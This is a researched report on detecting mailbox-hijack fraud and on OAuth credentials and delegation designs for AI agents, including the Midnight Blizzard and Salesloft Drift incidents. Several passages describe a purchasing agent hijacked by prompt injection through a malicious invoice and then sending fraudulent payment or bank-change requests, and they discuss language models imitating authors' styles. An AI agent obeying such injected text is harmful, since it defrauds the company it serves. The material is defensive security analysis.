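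The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted attacks differently and tested IdentityMailer on simulated ones. Still, false alarms became rare as the detectors became more specialized. None of the three detectors with low false-alarm rates covers a plain-text payment request from a hijacked mailbox.

### What researchers have measured since

All four studies used mail from 2018 or earlier, before employees had AI writing assistants. More recent work has refined the signals but offers little to replace those field measurements.

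Behavioral detection still faces the base-rate problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that behavioral detectors on their own raised far too many alerts, but the same signals became precise when the system weighted each by its rarity and added them up for each identity. The paper covers people, devices and services in general, and its results appear to come from simulation. Combining signals helps because genuine emails rarely show several unusual ones at once. If a login from a new city, a new inbox rule and an unusual recipient each accompany 1% of genuine emails and are independent, all three accompany one genuine email in a million. In practice they aren't fully independent (an employee on a business trip might well produce all three), so the real gain is smaller.

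One malicious message from a hijacked internal account makes no visible difference to the daily total if the account's owner sends a lot of mail. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) therefore measures whether the volume between one sender and one recipient is unusual for that pair. If a manager normally emails a clerk once a month, three emails in a day would stand out. The measure is much less useful for recipients the manager emails every day, such as accounts payable.

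Another approach is to compare parts of a message with each other. *PhishSigma++* (2026) describes an email whose visible link resembles an internal company address. Each field looks harmless alone, but the inconsistency between them exposes the fraud. The paper also notes that signs of bulk mailing, such as a reused template or a long list of recipients, become weak evidence when the attacker writes to a single employee. The number of recipients was the second most important feature in the 2019 lateral phishing detector.

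Detecting a hijacked mailbox may also require login records from well before the fraudulent email was sent. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) suggests that when attackers were active in a work account for a long time, one group may have broken in and sold the access to another. The break-in and the fraudulent email could then be weeks apart and come from different places.

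### Writing style as evidence of identity

Writing style was weak evidence even before AI assistants. When Stringhini and Thonnard removed every feature except writing habits, false positives for mailbox owners with 1,000 sent emails rose to 22%. One cause is length, since earlier research had found that identifying an author by style takes about 250 words, and 78% of the Enron emails were shorter.

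Dube returned to the idea with a small neural network for each sender, which reads an email character by character and predicts whether the account's owner wrote it. He reports high accuracy, but the test was easy. It covered two Enron employees, with 369 genuine emails each. For some of the fakes, the language model GPT-4 rewrote one employee's emails in the tone of the *New York Times*, whereas a criminal would ask it to imitate the employee. The rewriting made the emails longer and more formal, and Dube concedes that most readers would notice the difference.

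Researchers disagree on how well language models can disguise who wrote a message. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites experiments by Alperin and colleagues in which paraphrase and mimicry by language models substantially degraded the performance of authorship verification systems. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that models simply told to imitate someone do not evade such systems. Defenders can also use language models. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes a verification method that improves as the underlying model gets larger. It is too early to say that style can no longer expose a forger.

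The more serious problem is that genuine mail can stop matching its author's style when an AI assistant rewrites it. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to recognize 20 Enron employees by their writing, then had a language model rewrite 80 of their emails for clarity and professionalism. The rewriting cut the accuracy of a neural model designed to detect style from 71.3% to 18.8%, where guessing would give 5%. A simpler program based on words and character sequences fell from 93.8% to about 65%. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy much less. Telling the language model to preserve the author's voice did not restore most of the neural model's lost accuracy.

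In a test on 20 bloggers, eight original posts together were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts leveled off near 50% even as more were combined. Rewriting seems to make different people's writing styles more alike. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found similar convergence when language models rewrote 300 personal narratives.

Even if forgery stays difficult, a style check becomes less useful once the manager writes with an assistant. A detector that learned the manager's style from old, unassisted mail may correctly reject a criminal's imitation, but it will also reject the manager's own emails after an assistant polishes them. This increases false alarms, which were already the limiting factor.

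The email sample was small, and Malik and Awan trained their programs only on unassisted writing. A company could retrain its detector on assisted mail, and according to the forensic review, assisted text appears to carry detectable signatures of its own. Such a signature might show that a particular assistant had worked on a message, but it would be poor evidence of who was using the assistant, since many colleagues and the attacker could use the same one.

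### When an assistant drafts the mail

Stringhini and Thonnard foresaw a version of this problem with human assistants, who sometimes write emails for senior executives. IdentityMailer would flag these emails as forgeries. The researchers proposed learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account. This works when the two people have different habits, but an AI assistant's profile would describe a style that anyone can produce on request.

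Timing was a weak signal in 2018, and it is weaker when software can prepare or send mail while the owner sleeps. A message sent at 3 a.m. is then no longer unusual, and an attacker can just as easily schedule one for 10 a.m. Volume is also less useful because an owner with an AI assistant can send many more messages than before, which makes a malicious one harder to notice.

Assistants also spare attackers the work of personalizing messages, which used to hold them back. Only three of the 180 incidents in the lateral phishing study addressed recipients by name, and Ho and colleagues suspected that attackers did not think this was worth automating. A language model can now read the hijacked mailbox and write a different message to each of five people, with the right names and invoice numbers. A detector that relies on long recipient lists and stock phrases would miss these messages.

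The most reliable signals are those that don't depend on how an email is drafted: the place and device of a login, a new rule that hides replies, the age of a linked site, and whether the sender has any history with the recipient. Several of these would be missing in the case of the $48,000 invoice. If an attacker wrote to accounts payable from the manager's own mailbox, the recipient would be familiar and the email would need no link. A login from an unfamiliar city might still reveal the attacker, unless he was working through malware on the manager's own computer, where both the device and the network address would be the usual ones.

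## OAuth delegation and the theft of tokens, 2012 to 2025

Before OAuth, a person who wanted an application to handle their mail usually had to give it their password. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard of October 2012, described the drawbacks there. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any application exposed the password and everything it protected.

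With OAuth, an account owner signs in only at a server they already trust, and that server gives the application its own token. The token carries limited permissions, and the owner can cancel it without changing the password or affecting other applications. Companies now use OAuth to connect AI agents to mailboxes.

### Connecting an email assistant

Suppose the purchasing agent is an email assistant from an outside vendor, and the manager wants to connect it to a work mailbox. OAuth has names for the four parties. The manager is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, the mail provider's sign-in service is the authorization server, and the mail server is the resource server. In the "authorization code" flow, they connect as follows:

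1. The manager clicks a button to connect the mailbox. The assistant directs the manager's browser to the sign-in service, along with its own identifier, the scopes it wants and an address to return to.
2. The sign-in service authenticates the manager and shows a consent screen that lists the requested permissions, such as reading and sending mail.
3. If the manager agrees, the service sends the browser back to the assistant's address with an authorization code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
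4. The assistant's server sends the code straight to the sign-in service and proves its own identity, for instance with a secret that the vendor received when it registered the assistant.
5. The service checks that it issued the code to this client, then returns an access token and often a refresh token.
6. The assistant presents the access token to the mail server whenever it reads or sends mail.

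The code keeps the access token out of the browser, where it might leak through the history or a log. A thief who copies the code still has to pass the identity check in step 4. An application on a phone can't rely on a built-in secret for that check, because anyone can take a copy of the application apart and find the secret. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, requires such applications to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The application generates a new secret for each connection and sends a hash of it (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret) in step 1. It then sends the secret itself in step 4, so someone who has only the code can't complete the exchange.

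In the standard's examples, an access token lasts an hour. The assistant then uses the refresh token, which it sends only to the sign-in service, to get a new access token with the same permissions or fewer. The manager doesn't have to be present, so the assistant can keep working overnight.

Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target for thieves because each one represents all the access that the owner granted to the client. A client with its own secret must present it along with the refresh token, so a thief who has only the token shouldn't be able to use it. For clients without a secret, one permitted safeguard is rotation, in which the service issues a new refresh token at every use and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real client hold the same refresh token, one of them will eventually present a canceled token, which alerts the service to the theft.

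The manager may see the consent screen only once. After that, the assistant can use its permissions without asking again, and nothing in the OAuth flow records why it sent a particular email. If an attacker hijacks the assistant in March, the assistant can still use the permissions that the manager granted in January.

### Naming the agent in the token

An agent often needs access to more than one system. Suppose the purchasing agent, having read an invoice, has to look up the supplier in the company's supplier database. Under the token exchange standard of January 2020, by Jones and colleagues, it can trade a token it already has for one that works there. It sends the authorization server a "subject token" that represents the manager and an "actor token" that represents the agent. If the server's policy calls for delegation, the new token identifies both. Decoded, it might look like this:

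```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example",
  "exp": 1767225600,
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent@company.example"
  }
}
```

Each line is a "claim". The first three name the token's issuer, name the system that should accept it (its "audience"), and give its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here midnight on January 1, 2026. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the manager, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent using the manager's authority. The supplier database can log both names and apply stricter rules to the agent. For example, it might let the manager edit bank details but let the agent only read them.

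If the agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token has the same subject and scope but no "act" claim, so the database treats the agent as the manager and logs only the manager's name. An investigator who found a fraudulent change of bank details could not tell from that log whether the manager or the agent had made it. The token may include the identifier of the client that requested it, which would help, but the standard does not require this.

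The manager's token can contain a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that may act for the manager. The authorization server can then refuse a token exchange if another agent requests it. This helps defend against impersonators, which would need the real agent's credentials.

When one agent hands work to another, the token's "act" claims nest, with the current actor on the outside and earlier ones inside. The receiving system must base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. If an attacker hijacked the first agent in a chain and a trusted second agent made the final request, the token would record the first agent's part, but under the standard, the receiving system could not refuse the request on that ground.

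Token exchange also complicates revocation. The old and new tokens aren't tightly linked, so canceling the manager's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the ones derived from it. A company that discovers a hijacked agent may have to find and cancel those separately or wait for them to expire. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute.

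The "act" claim helps the server that receives the token and anyone who can read that server's logs, but a clerk in accounts payable who gets an email from the agent never sees it. Support for the claim is also uneven. In April 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), one of many attempts to adapt OAuth to agents, was still proposing a consistent way to use the claim across several token formats.

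### Binding a token to a key

All the tokens described so far can be bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A client has to show its token to every server it uses, so a dishonest or compromised server can try the token elsewhere. Tokens also end up in log files. The audience claim limits this reuse if every server checks it, but a thief can still use the token at its intended server.

Two standards address this by tying the token to a private key. The first, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, February 2020), adapts mutual TLS to OAuth. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token.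 When the purchasing agent connects to the mail server, the mail server compares that hash with the certificate on the connection and rejects the request if they don't match.

Mutual TLS is awkward for browser applications because browsers tend to interrupt the user with a menu of certificates. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) serves the same purpose without client certificates. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a new proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server may also require the proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied, so that nobody can prepare proofs in advance.

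Either method stops an attacker who has the token but not the key, such as someone who reads the token in a log or controls a fake or compromised server that receives it from the client. An attacker who also copies the key can use the token. A key inside a hardware security module is much harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the client can still have the module sign requests for as long as the client is running. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defense within DPoP against malicious code running inside a browser application, because the code can use the signing key just as the application does.

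A hijacked purchasing agent would also pass, since it signs its own requests with its own key. The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request either, so it can't be used to check the text of an email or the account number in it. Key binding is therefore a strong defense against some stolen credentials, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked agent or a compromised principal. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend it for access tokens in general, though they acknowledge that some systems can't use it for architectural or performance reasons.

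### Why "send mail" is too broad

Suppose the manager wants the agent to send email only to suppliers and only about open orders. An OAuth scope is a plain string that the authorization server defines, such as "mail.send". The mail provider could add a string for mail to suppliers, but it would need to know who this company's suppliers are and add another string for every other restriction a customer might want.

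Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, offered an alternative in May 2023. A client can send structured data in a parameter called "authorization_details", in addition to scopes or in place of them. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a specified account. The authorization server uses these details to ask for the owner's consent, and together with the payment server it enforces them. A request from the purchasing agent might contain this:

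```json
{
  "type": "supplier_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["billing@supplier.example"],
  "orders": ["PO-1042"]
}
```

The standard defines "type" and "actions", but the mail provider would have to invent the other two fields. A mail server could easily enforce the list of recipients. Under this permission, a hijacked agent could not write to accounts payable, which would block the fraudulent request about the $48,000 invoice.

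The restriction to open orders is much harder to enforce. A server can check that an email mentions PO-1042, but the sender can mention the order while asking the supplier to ship the goods to a criminal's warehouse. Deciding what a message is about requires interpreting it, and OAuth has no method for that.

Payments suit this approach better because a few exact fields describe them. If the manager approved $48,000 to the supplier's real account, the bank could refuse a transfer to any other. But the client fills in the request, so a hijacked agent could put the criminal's account number next to the supplier's name, and the manager would have to notice the wrong number on the consent screen.

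Detailed permissions are also harder to manage than scopes. When a client asks for a new token, the authorization server often has to decide whether the request goes beyond what the owner approved. It has no standard way to compare two sets of details, because their meaning depends on the system. Permission to write, for example, may include permission to read in one system but not in another. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the 2023 standard also gave clients no way to look up which details a server accepts. Developers therefore have to agree on them privately, which is manageable between a bank and a few payment companies but much less so for an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers.

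Surapani and colleagues conclude more generally that a system should check authority each time an agent calls a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. Rich authorization requests provide a format for stating limits on that authority, but someone still has to write a rule for each action, and a server has to apply it.

### Consent phishing

An attacker can get a token without stealing it by persuading the account owner to grant one. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application and emails the owner a link to its consent screen. If the owner accepts, according to Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (May 2025), the attacker receives access tokens with the requested scopes, and refresh tokens for continuing access to the account.

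The usual advice about phishing is of little use here. The consent screen can be the mail provider's real one, so checking the web address reveals nothing wrong. The victim can pass a second-factor check and still give the attacker access to the mailbox. Changing the password may not end that access, because the application never used the password. Key binding doesn't help either, because the token was issued to the malicious application itself.

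The best clue to a malicious application is on the consent screen. One screen that Microsoft reproduced showed a permissions request from an unverified application called "Share-File Point Document", a name that a hurried employee could take for a shared file. In one campaign, users who clicked Cancel were still at risk, because the sign-in service returned the browser to the application's address, as OAuth provides, and the attackers then redirected it to a fake login page for a second attempt.

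Microsoft mainly recommends limiting which applications employees can approve. An administrator can let them approve only applications the company has registered, or those from verified publishers that ask for low-risk permissions. This is sensible, because employees have little basis for judging an unfamiliar application by its name. The restriction also means that an administrator has to review any email assistant that asks to send mail, and an attacker can make a malicious application look like such an assistant.

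Microsoft gives no count of victims. It says almost a quarter of its recent incident-response cases with a known point of entry involved phishing or social engineering, but that figure includes every form of phishing, so the share due to malicious applications is unknown.

### Midnight Blizzard

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion into its corporate systems and traced it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers used OAuth without tricking anyone into clicking a link.

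The attackers began with password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft, quoted in iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, this got them into an old test environment that didn't require a second factor. There they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more OAuth applications and a user account that could consent to them in the corporate environment. They then used the test application to grant the new ones the "full_access_as_app" role, which gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

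An application with this role acts in its own right, not for a particular employee. It uses a separate OAuth flow, "client credentials", in which an application obtains a token by proving its own identity. The mailboxes' owners don't see a consent screen, so even an alert employee could not have refused access.

The mail servers worked as designed when they accepted the attackers' tokens. The applications were registered, an account with the power to consent had approved them, and their role covered what they did. Checking the tokens would have revealed nothing wrong, because the attackers controlled the process that issues permissions. To find the fraud, a defender would have had to ask why a test application could grant access to corporate mail, or who had created the new applications. iTnews also reports that intruders had entered Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) cloud email in December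 2023.

### Salesloft Drift

The largest of these thefts involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reported on August 26 in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the theft began no later than August 8 and continued until at least August 18. The attackers counted the records in a customer's system, then exported large volumes of them. One query requested employees' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of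 more than 700 potentially affected organizations, but this figure does not show how many lost data.

On August 9, the attackers also used tokens for an integration called Drift Email to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. OAuth limited the damage here as intended, since a stolen administrator's password could have exposed far more.

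The attackers used stolen but valid tokens. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software, and the investigators do not describe any manipulation of the chat agent itself. Most of the attackers' network addresses that Google published belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and some of their requests carried unusual software names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses would have blocked requests from Tor.

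Key binding might also have blocked the attackers, depending on where Drift stored its private keys. Keys in a hardware module would have made the copied tokens useless on the attackers' machines, but keys stored beside the tokens could have been stolen with them.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. No one had to change a password, which is one advantage of OAuth over shared passwords. But the attackers had already had about 12 days to use the tokens. They had also searched the copied records for other secrets, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The investigators believe the main purpose of the theft was to collect such credentials.

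Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable other exposed credentials, such as an Amazon key pasted into a support case, so each victim had to find and replace its own. Salesloft's August 20 notice gave customers little reason to start. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that it told them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Google issued a public warning on August 26 and extended it two days later to every token stored in or connected to Drift.

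## Credentials that name the agent and its principal, 2025 and 2026

With an ordinary OAuth token, a server can check what an application may do in someone's account, but it often can't determine whether an AI agent is making the request, which of a vendor's agents it is, or what job the account's owner gave it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and standards writers proposed several credentials to supply this information, and they disagree about how much of it requires anything new.

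### Three linked tokens

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed that an agent carry three tokens. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that lets a service confirm who a person is through a server called the OpenID Provider. For the purchasing manager, that server would be the company's sign-in service.

The manager's ID token comes from this provider, which issues and signs it just as it does at an everyday login.

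The agent has its own ID token. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so in the background when the manager creates the agent. The token may contain only a unique identifier or describe the agent in detail, including what it can't do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent signs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal gives it everything a doctor would get, including a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent works from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

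The delegation token is the new part. The manager signs it, and it refers to both ID tokens, for instance by their hashes. The purchasing agent's might look like this when decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "manager@company.example",
  "sub": "purchasing-agent@company.example",
  "user_id_token_hash": "b7e1d04c...",
  "agent_id_token_hash": "4c09fa52...",
  "goal": "Handle orders and supplier correspondence",
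  "resources": [
    { "name": "purchasing-mailbox", "actions": ["read", "send"] },
    { "name": "supplier-database", "actions": ["read"] }
  ],
  "exp": 1780336800,
  "revocation_check": "https://login.company.example/revoked",
  "audit_log": "https://login.company.example/agent-log"
}
```

The hashes tie the grant to one manager and one agent, so attaching it to a different agent would invalidate the manager's signature. The goal is guidance that services can use to direct the agent to the right place. Servers enforce the list of resources. The token expires at 6 p.m. UTC on June 1, 2026. Until then, a server can use the last two addresses to check whether the manager has withdrawn the grant and to record what the agent does.

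When the agent requests a supplier's record, the database checks the signatures on all three tokens, compares the hashes, and confirms that the list allows the request. An impostor would fail because it has no grant signed by the manager. A thief with copies of all three tokens would pass unless the database also required proof that the requester holds a private key.

Under the token exchange standard of 2020, the authorization server signs the token that names the agent and the user. South and colleagues want the user's own signature, to prevent forgeries and to ensure that the user knowingly granted the privileges. But a signature can't prove that the user understood what they were granting. The user may have approved a form without reading it, and an attacker who controls the user's account may be able to sign a valid delegation token with the user's key.

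The tokens can also work between companies if the companies' sign-in services have agreed to trust each other. For example, the supplier's agent contacts the purchasing agent about an invoice and presents its credentials. The purchasing agent asks the supplier's provider to confirm them. Before answering, that provider checks the purchasing agent's identity with the purchasing company's provider. The purchasing agent then presents its own credentials in return, so that each agent has confirmed whom the other represents.

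### How long the grant lasts

South and colleagues say a delegation token should carry conditions on its validity, such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. Expiry works even if nobody notices that something is wrong, but a thief or hijacker can use the token until it expires. Revocation can be much faster, as long as the server checks the token's status before accepting it.

An agent that deals with many services would have to sign in to each one separately. It could skip this by presenting its delegation token directly, but South and colleagues warn that the service would then have less assurance that the token is still current.

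Frequent checks reduce privacy, because a provider that confirms every request learns which services the agent uses. An alternative is the verifiable credential, a signed set of claims. The holder can present it without involving a central provider each time, and can disclose only the claims a service needs. But developers would then have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, including revocation. South and colleagues think that a hybrid of OpenID Connect and verifiable credentials is often the most practical choice.

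### Why written instructions are not enough

The "resources" list in the example limits which data, tools and accounts the agent may use. South and colleagues call this resource scoping. Task scoping limits what the agent may do. The task can be as broad as "draft a financial report" or as narrow as creating one database entry.

Conventional software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. If a directory is read-only for the agent, the operating system blocks every attempt to write there, whatever the agent's reasons. Tasks are harder to list. "Handle supplier correspondence" covers thousands of possible emails, and a formal policy that specified each one would be enormous.

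Plain language suits tasks much better, because a manager can write "don't share confidential prices" without learning a policy language. However, "confidential" may mean different things in different contexts, and two such instructions can conflict. The language model that interprets them is also the part of the agent that prompt injection targets. South and colleagues conclude that plain-language limits are too unreliable to use alone. They propose using these limits for guidance and structured resource limits for enforcement, so that an attacker who tricks the model still can't use resources outside the agent's permissions.

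South and colleagues suggest that a language model could help write the structured limits. In their example, a user asks for an agent to have access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the folders with financial data. The model turns this into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves them. They acknowledge that the user may miss a mistranslation, especially in a long policy, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write broader rules than the user wanted. The rules may also go out of date as the company adds new folders.

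Resource limits have another weakness in organizational email. The purchasing agent's token gives it read-only access to the supplier database, so a hijacker can't use it to change a supplier's bank details there. But the agent is also allowed to send email, so the hijacker can have it ask an accounts payable clerk, who can edit those details, to make the change. If the clerk complies, the clerk becomes the confused deputy, even though both servers enforced the token correctly.

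### Consent for a named agent

The usual OAuth consent screen names an application. If the application hosts several agents, the user doesn't know which agent will use the permission. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed a way to ask for consent to one particular agent. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards including OAuth.

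Suppose the purchasing agent runs inside a procurement application. The application sends the manager's browser to the authorization server as usual but adds a parameter, "requested_agent", that identifies the purchasing agent. The server checks that it recognizes the agent, then shows the manager the application, the agent and the requested scopes. If the manager agrees, the server issues an authorization code that works only for this combination of manager, application and agent.

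Whoever redeems the code must also present a token that proves the agent's identity. The server refuses if that identity differs from the one the manager approved. Otherwise it issues an access token that names the manager in the "sub" claim, the agent in "act" and the application in "azp". In Senarath's example, an agent called "agent-finance-v1" gets an hour's permission to read email and write to a calendar.

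Token exchange can already put an agent's name in a token, but Senarath points out that it doesn't by itself provide a way to ask the user about that agent. The draft adds one and gives investigators the names of all three parties. Its stated aim is explicit consent, but its detailed rules provide only that the server "may" display a consent screen. They also have the application send the agent's identity token to the server, so an attacker who controlled the application could collect it. Senarath leaves issuing and protecting that token to others, but acknowledges that the security of the whole flow relies heavily on it. The May version expired on November 3, 2025, because Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months.

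### Agents as ordinary software

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that existing standards already cover most of what agents need. Their draft first appeared in March 2026, and by July its authors included employees of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning running software, such as a web service, that has to identify itself to other software. An agent sends information to a language model, calls the tool the model chooses, and repeats this until the task is done. Companies have given identities to other kinds of workload for years.

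Under this approach, the purchasing agent has one permanent identifier, such as spiffe://company.example/agents/purchasing. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely deployed system for naming workloads and giving them credentials. Before issuing a credential, the company's identity system can check what software the agent is running, where it is running and how it is configured. The credential ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. It expires soon after it is issued, and the system renews it automatically. Kasselman and colleagues reject the static API key, a long-lived secret that works for anyone who has it.

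They also require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. The program around the model holds the keys and attaches them to requests. A malicious invoice can't make the model reveal a key, because the model doesn't have one. It can still make the model choose a harmful action, which the program would carry out with valid credentials. The rule is a good defense against one way of stealing credentials, but it doesn't prevent hijacking.

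In Kasselman and colleagues' design, the agent is an OAuth client and gets permission to act for a person through the ordinary authorization code flow. The access token names the manager in "sub" and the agent in "client_id". The consent screen can already name an agent that is registered as its own client, so something like Senarath's extra parameter is needed only when many agents share one application's registration.

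| Proposal | Who signs the grant | Where the manager appears | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The manager | The manager's ID token | The agent's ID token |
| Senarath | The authorization server | "sub" | "act", with the application in "azp" |
| Kasselman and colleagues | The authorization server | "sub" | "client_id" |

The draft went to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad interest and some criticism. Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take up the work but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". He said it was unclear whether WIMSE's own tools were enough or whether critical steps also needed OAuth.

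In July, according to the IETF minutes, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether software with only a client identifier and a secret would count. The second objection matters in practice, because a purchasing agent on the company's own servers fits the workload model well, since the company can inspect it before issuing a credential, but an assistant that an employee runs on a laptop under their own login fits much less well.

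The working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September 9, 2026, the IETF's entry for the draft listed it as replaced by a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System). Adoption makes the text a starting point for the group's work, not an approved standard.

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo summarizes the draft's position as saying that the field has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads sign in to their platforms without static API keys. These examples show that the method works in commercial systems, but they involve customers' software proving its identity to an AI or data company, whereas an email agent must prove its identity to everyone else's systems.

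Carleton's draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) says companies now create agents for individual channels, code repositories or work pipelines. The employee who sets up an agent usually has no authority to arrange credentials for it at every outside service, so in practice all of a customer's agents share a single credential. If one misbehaves, the outside service can't tell which.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic but does not speak for it in the draft, proposes that the platform hosting the agents vouch for each one. An administrator at the customer would tell the outside service once to trust the platform's signature for that customer. The service would then accept any agent the platform vouched for, including agents it had never seen, and grant permissions according to properties such as the agent's team or role. This would again make it possible to trace an action to one agent,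 and adding an agent would require no extra work at the service. It would also make the platform a valuable target, because an attacker who could sign as the platform could invent agents at will. Carleton calls the draft exploratory. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it wouldn't yet name the purchasing manager.

### When one agent hires another

The purchasing agent may give part of its work to a second agent, such as one that reads scanned invoices. It is easiest to let the second agent use the first one's credentials. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli told the IETF group that all requests then appear to servers to come from the first agent. He proposed a system, PEDIGREE, that would record each step of delegation separately. Others at the meeting questioned how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key, and suggested that existing OAuth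 methods could prevent the sharing.

A safer arrangement gives each agent its own credential and lets permissions only shrink along the chain. If *P*₁ is the set of permissions that the manager gives the purchasing agent, and *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on are the sets that later agents receive, then

*P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃ ⊇ …

where ⊇ means that each set contains the whole of the next one. The purchasing agent can read and send mail, so it could let the invoice reader read mail but could not let it approve payments.

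Cryptography can enforce this. In one common design, each agent signs a short record that names the next agent and the permissions it is passing on. The server that receives the final request checks every record back to the manager's original grant, and refuses the request if a signature is invalid or any record adds a permission. The records also show who took part, and no later agent can remove an earlier one without detection. In the token exchange standard, by contrast, earlier agents are listed in the token only for information.

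Such a chain would have stopped the payment in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, because the signed records would have shown the payment service that the user had granted only read permission.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, notes that a language model may still decide how much authority to pass on. The cryptography only prevents it from passing on more than it has. A careless or hijacked purchasing agent can still pass on all the authority the manager gave it.

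South and colleagues considered chains in which the agents communicate in plain language. A project-management agent might ask an accounting agent for financial data and describe the limits the user has set. The accounting agent replies with its own structured interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to just the total amount and vendor name in the "transactions2025" dataset. The user or the first agent then approves this version, and the system logs it. This helps with misunderstandings between honest agents. A hijacked first agent couldn't be trusted to approve the limits, so sensitive requests would need the user's approval.

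The survey describes other systems that limit what happens after the first contact. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests. The supplier's agent could be allowed to write to the purchasing agent without gaining any right to have its requests carried out. Bounded Agents keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A company might let its agent read outside mail and write to accounts payable, but forbid it to write to accounts payable after reading outside mail. This rule would have blocked the $48,000 request, but it would also block many legitimate questions about invoices.

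### Hardware keys and access that ends mid-task

An attacker who breaks into the machine where an agent runs may be able to copy its private key. Kasselman and colleagues say organizations can reduce this risk by keeping the key in protected hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip found in many computers) or a secure enclave (an isolated part of a processor). The hardware signs for the agent, so the key never leaves it. Their draft makes this optional, partly because not every machine has such hardware.

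Hardware can also supply evidence about the software on a machine, so an identity system could refuse to issue a credential unless the agent's code matches an approved version. This would detect a program that an intruder had altered, but not prompt injection, because a hijacked purchasing agent still runs the code the company approved and differs only in the text it has read.

Sending such evidence to a distant server is also difficult. In many networks, the encrypted connection ends at a proxy, an intermediate server that opens a new connection to the destination. A proposal presented at the July IETF meeting would put the evidence in two new web headers so that it still reaches the destination. One participant saw a critical flaw in the proposal, and another said that combining evidence about the platform with evidence about the key was very complex.

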